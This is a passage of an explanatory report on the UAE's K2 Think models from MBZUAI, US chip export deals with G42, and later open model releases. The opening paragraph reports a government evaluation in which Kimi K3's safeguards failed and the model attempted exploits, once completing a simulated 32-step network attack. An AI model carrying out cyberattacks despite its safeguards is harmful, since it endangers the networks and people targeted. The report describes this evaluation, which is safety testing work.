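The same month, a joint evaluation by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company. K2 Think's launch report has no comparable test, only a measure of how often the model agreed to help with cyberattacks, not how useful that help would have been.

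## How does K2 Think fit the UAE's AI plans and its chip deals with the United States?

K2 Think gave the UAE a home-grown model to show the world, but it is linked to the country's American chip deals mostly by timing and publicity. Some of the same people and companies took part in both, but there is no evidence that chips from the deals trained the model or that the model helped to secure the deals. MBZUAI has since replaced the Chinese base model with its own, though its description of the result as "fully sovereign" leaves out a lot.

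### What the UAE wants from its own models

The UAE has had a national AI strategy since 2017, and its leaders hope AI will help replace income from oil. Training its own models, rather than buying access to foreign ones, gives the country a supply that no foreign company can cut off, people who know how to build more, and prestige. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who chairs MBZUAI's trustees, said at the launch that K2 Think reflected a commitment to systems "developed by our institutions and shared with the world".

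MBZUAI does the research, while G42 runs data centres, sells cloud computing and invests in other companies. The university's Institute of Foundation Models dates from May 2025 and has staff in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *K2 Horizon*. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, sits on the university's board, and he and Al Mubarak belong to Abu Dhabi's council on AI and advanced technology. Before K2 Think, MBZUAI and G42 had produced the Arabic model Jais together, and MBZUAI had released K2-65B, which it trained from scratch.

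### G42's move from Chinese to American suppliers

G42 once bought equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and held shares in Chinese technology firms, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. American officials and members of Congress worried that G42 might pass American technology to China. In December 2023 Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Its investment fund sold its Chinese holdings soon afterwards.

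In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its software on Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies gave security assurances to the US and UAE governments.

K2 Think's launch advertised Cerebras, whose hardware serves the model to users and in which G42 already had a financial interest. G42 began buying supercomputers from Cerebras in 2023 and accounted for 87% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2024, according to Cerebras's stock-market filing. G42 also agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares, and a US national-security panel cleared the purchase in 2025.

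MBZUAI used a Chinese base model even though G42 had broken with Chinese suppliers. Washington was concerned that American technology would reach China through the UAE, and downloading Alibaba's published weights does not send any American technology to China.

### The chip deals, step by step

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, and sellers often need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The terms for the UAE have changed several times since 2025.

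In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the UAE and the United States agreed to cooperate on AI and semiconductors. The UAE also announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that it would be the largest such site outside the United States. The core of the plan is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with American partners and NVIDIA chips. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would allow the UAE to import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, though each export still needed approval.

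The first approvals went to American companies. Microsoft said in November 2025 that under earlier licences it had built up computing power in the UAE equal to 21,500 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips. New licences from September allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more.

On 19 November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips to both G42 and the Saudi company Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements.

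On 10 July 2026 BIS went much further and let some buyers receive advanced chips without individual licences. These buyers are UAE government agencies, two local AI companies and a list of American ones, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Steptoe's *Department of Commerce upgrades the UAE to favorable export control status* identifies the local companies as G42 and its cloud business, Core42. The American companies include Amazon, Apple and xAI, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). Other businesses in the UAE still need a licence or BIS approval.

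If G42 and Core42 do not become American companies by 6 April 2027, they must apply to BIS to keep their approved status. BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi.

The rule that covered the chips also made it easier to export military equipment and satellites, and BIS justified it partly by the UAE's help against Iran. In October 2026 NVIDIA said that its plans for the region "have not changed" despite the Iran conflict (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

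By November there was new uncertainty, as members of Congress pressed for several chip-control bills in the annual defence legislation. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the existing Gulf deals should survive because they are based on agreements between governments.

The November licence and the July rule establish what G42 may buy, but not how many chips have arrived. Stargate UAE's developers had planned to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026, a fifth of the cluster and 4% of the full campus.

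### Would the exports strengthen or weaken American control?

Supporters argue that selling chips to the UAE ties it to American technology. G42's history gives this argument some support, since the company gave up Chinese hardware and investments to keep its access to American suppliers. BIS also stations an export-control officer in the country. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, defended the July rule and said it would improve AI security.

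Critics worry mainly about China. They fear that someone could smuggle chips out of the UAE, or that a data centre there could rent the chips' computing power to Chinese customers. Mattone (2026) reports the second fear in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*. Under American law, companies with headquarters in China need a licence for advanced chips even when they receive them in the UAE, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Renting is harder to police, because an inspector who counts the chips in a building still can't see who is using them.

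Another objection is that the campus would put a lot of computing power outside the United States, where the government has less control over it. BIS maintains that the exports won't hold back data-centre construction in the United States. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argued in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it was unclear what the United States had received for relaxing the rules.

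The July rule also raises a question about motives, because MGX had used a digital currency from a company linked to Trump's family to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the rule and called for the commerce secretary to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

The argument that the chip deals give the United States influence is stronger while Washington can still refuse exports. Case-by-case licensing let it refuse any application, but the July rule removed much of that leverage. The April 2027 deadline preserves some of it, because G42 still has something to lose.

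### Did the deals have anything to do with K2 Think?

K2 Think came out four months after the May agreement and two months before G42's licence, so it cannot have been trained on the chips that the licence covered. MBZUAI's launch announcement doesn't identify the training hardware and mentions Cerebras only as the company that would run the finished model. The training may well have used American chips from an earlier shipment, but that would not connect K2 Think to the 2025 deals.

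In the launch announcement, Al Mubarak, Xiao and the university's president, Eric Xing, talked about research, openness and the UAE's standing in AI, but did not mention the chip agreements. Xiao said that K2 Think had shifted AI from "bigger is better" to "smarter is better", while his company was planning one of the world's largest data centres. Promoting a small model did little to support the case for needing five gigawatts, although a small model with many users still needs a lot of hardware.

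The model may have helped the UAE's image in Washington as a sign that the country had skilled researchers as well as money, but neither the licence terms nor the July rule depends on the UAE having its own models.

K2 Think is mixed evidence of national capability. Its makers showed that they could run reinforcement learning, build a fast public service and publish their methods, but not that they could train a strong base model, since they used Alibaba's. Much of the model's skill at mathematics also came from a Chinese team's public dataset. K2-65B was less capable but better evidence, because MBZUAI had developed it from the start.

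### Replacing Qwen

MBZUAI responded in December 2025 with K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter base model that it trained from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens, most of them from natural text such as web pages, academic papers and code. It then trained the model on another 2.7 trillion tokens in a stage called mid-training, which taught it to reason and handle longer documents. The institute published the weights, the training data and code, and intermediate versions of the model. K2-V2 carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to LLM360's *K2-V2-Instruct*.

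K2 Think V2 followed on 27 January 2026. Its developers started from a fine-tuned version of K2-V2 and applied reinforcement learning for about 250 steps, using an expanded set of the Guru problems. They also published the new problems and the code. Outsiders can now inspect every stage, including the training of the base model.

### What "sovereign" leaves out

MBZUAI described V2 as "100% sovereign" and said that it used "only IFM-curated data", referring to its Institute of Foundation Models. "Sovereign" here means that one institution in the UAE chose the data and controlled every stage of training, which is a real change from K2 Think. But foreign models generated a large share of the curated text used to train K2-V2 to reason.

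*K2-V2* names the outside models that wrote some of its training data. For mid-training, the team collected more than 250 million mathematics problems and had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B write solutions. It added an NVIDIA dataset with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Other Qwen models wrote examples of more than 100 reasoning patterns, such as checking a quick first guess with slower analysis. In the earlier stage, a model from the French company Mistral had already written questions and answers about web pages, totaling roughly 950 billion words.

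The foreign models' solutions seem to have mattered a great deal. K2-V2 scored 0% on AIME 2025 before mid-training and 53.2% after the third of four mid-training stages. Other training material changed too, so the solutions may not explain the whole gain, but they were included to teach the model to reason.

So Qwen's role changed from supplying the model to helping write the text used to train it. This makes the institute less dependent on Qwen, because it holds the text and has published it, and anyone can check it for errors or replace parts of it. But Alibaba already had no way to withdraw the Qwen2.5 weights once people had downloaded them under an open licence, so MBZUAI mainly gained the ability to see and change everything that went into its model.

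The team trained K2-V2 on American hardware, NVIDIA's H200 chips. It split each batch of 1,200 text sequences into groups of three and gave each group eight chips, which implies that about 3,200 chips worked together. G42's November 2025 licence allowed up to 35,000 newer, faster chips, about eleven times as many. The UAE therefore needs far less hardware to train a model like K2-V2 than it is seeking to import, but it still needs some chips, and the United States can refuse to sell them. G42 may even have to become an American company to keep its present access.

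K2-V2 was not especially strong in Arabic either. By MBZUAI's own measurements, it scored 65.5 on an Arabic test of general knowledge, compared with 74.1 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Arabic web text made up only about 2% of K2-V2's main training data.

### How well did the new models do?

K2-V2 nearly matched the original K2 Think system in mathematics even before the reinforcement learning that produced K2 Think V2. The table gives the makers' results as percentages. K2-V2's scores are for its fine-tuned version at high reasoning effort. Olmo 3 is a fully open American model.

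| | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| K2 Think, bare model | 77.7 | 66.5 |
| K2 Think, full system | 81.2 | 73.8 |
| K2-V2 | 80.2 | 71.4 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 73.3 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 88.8 | 84.2 |

The Qwen3-235B-A22B scores are much higher than those in K2 Think's launch report, probably because MBZUAI had switched to Alibaba's improved July 2025 version. K2-V2 was clearly behind that version.

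MBZUAI reported further gains for K2 Think V2 on both competitions and on tests of science and following instructions. It also said the model refused 89.5% of requests for code to exploit software flaws and no longer tended to refuse harmless questions.

The independent testing company Artificial Analysis also evaluated V2, which scored four points higher than K2-V2 on the company's combined index. The score for reasoning over long documents rose from 33% to 53%. The "hallucination rate", or how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know, fell from 89% to 52%. That is a large improvement, but 52% is still high for a model that MBZUAI recommended for investment decisions. Artificial Analysis ranked V2 joint first for openness, with K2-V2 and Olmo 3.

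### K2 Horizon, the next generation

On 3 September 2026 the institute released K2 Horizon, a family of six models trained from scratch. The smallest has 0.9 billion parameters and the largest 375 billion, of which it uses about 23 billion for each token. The models are general-purpose and can also act as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks. V2's developers had not trained it to do this. Xing told Reuters that he wanted to set "a reference point for what a truly open model release can look like", according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026).

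At first, the release was less complete than that. Cornelißen checked it the next day and found that the public could not yet open the main training datasets. The largest model's page promised that its data and training code would come later. By November, *K2-Horizon* (2026) listed 21.6 terabytes of published training data and 380 intermediate versions of the models. For the later training stages, it offers the programs to regenerate the data.

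The largest model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, 30 points above its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). In the makers' own tests, it came first or second among five open-weight models on most coding and agent tasks but trailed on expert-level science. Three of the smaller models still copy the number and width of their layers from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, though not their weights.

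K2 Horizon has also begun to be used as a base for other Emirati models. *Jais 3* (2026), the latest of the Arabic models, was made by training K2 Horizon's finished versions further. The average score on Arabic tests rose by 9 to 35 points, depending on the model.
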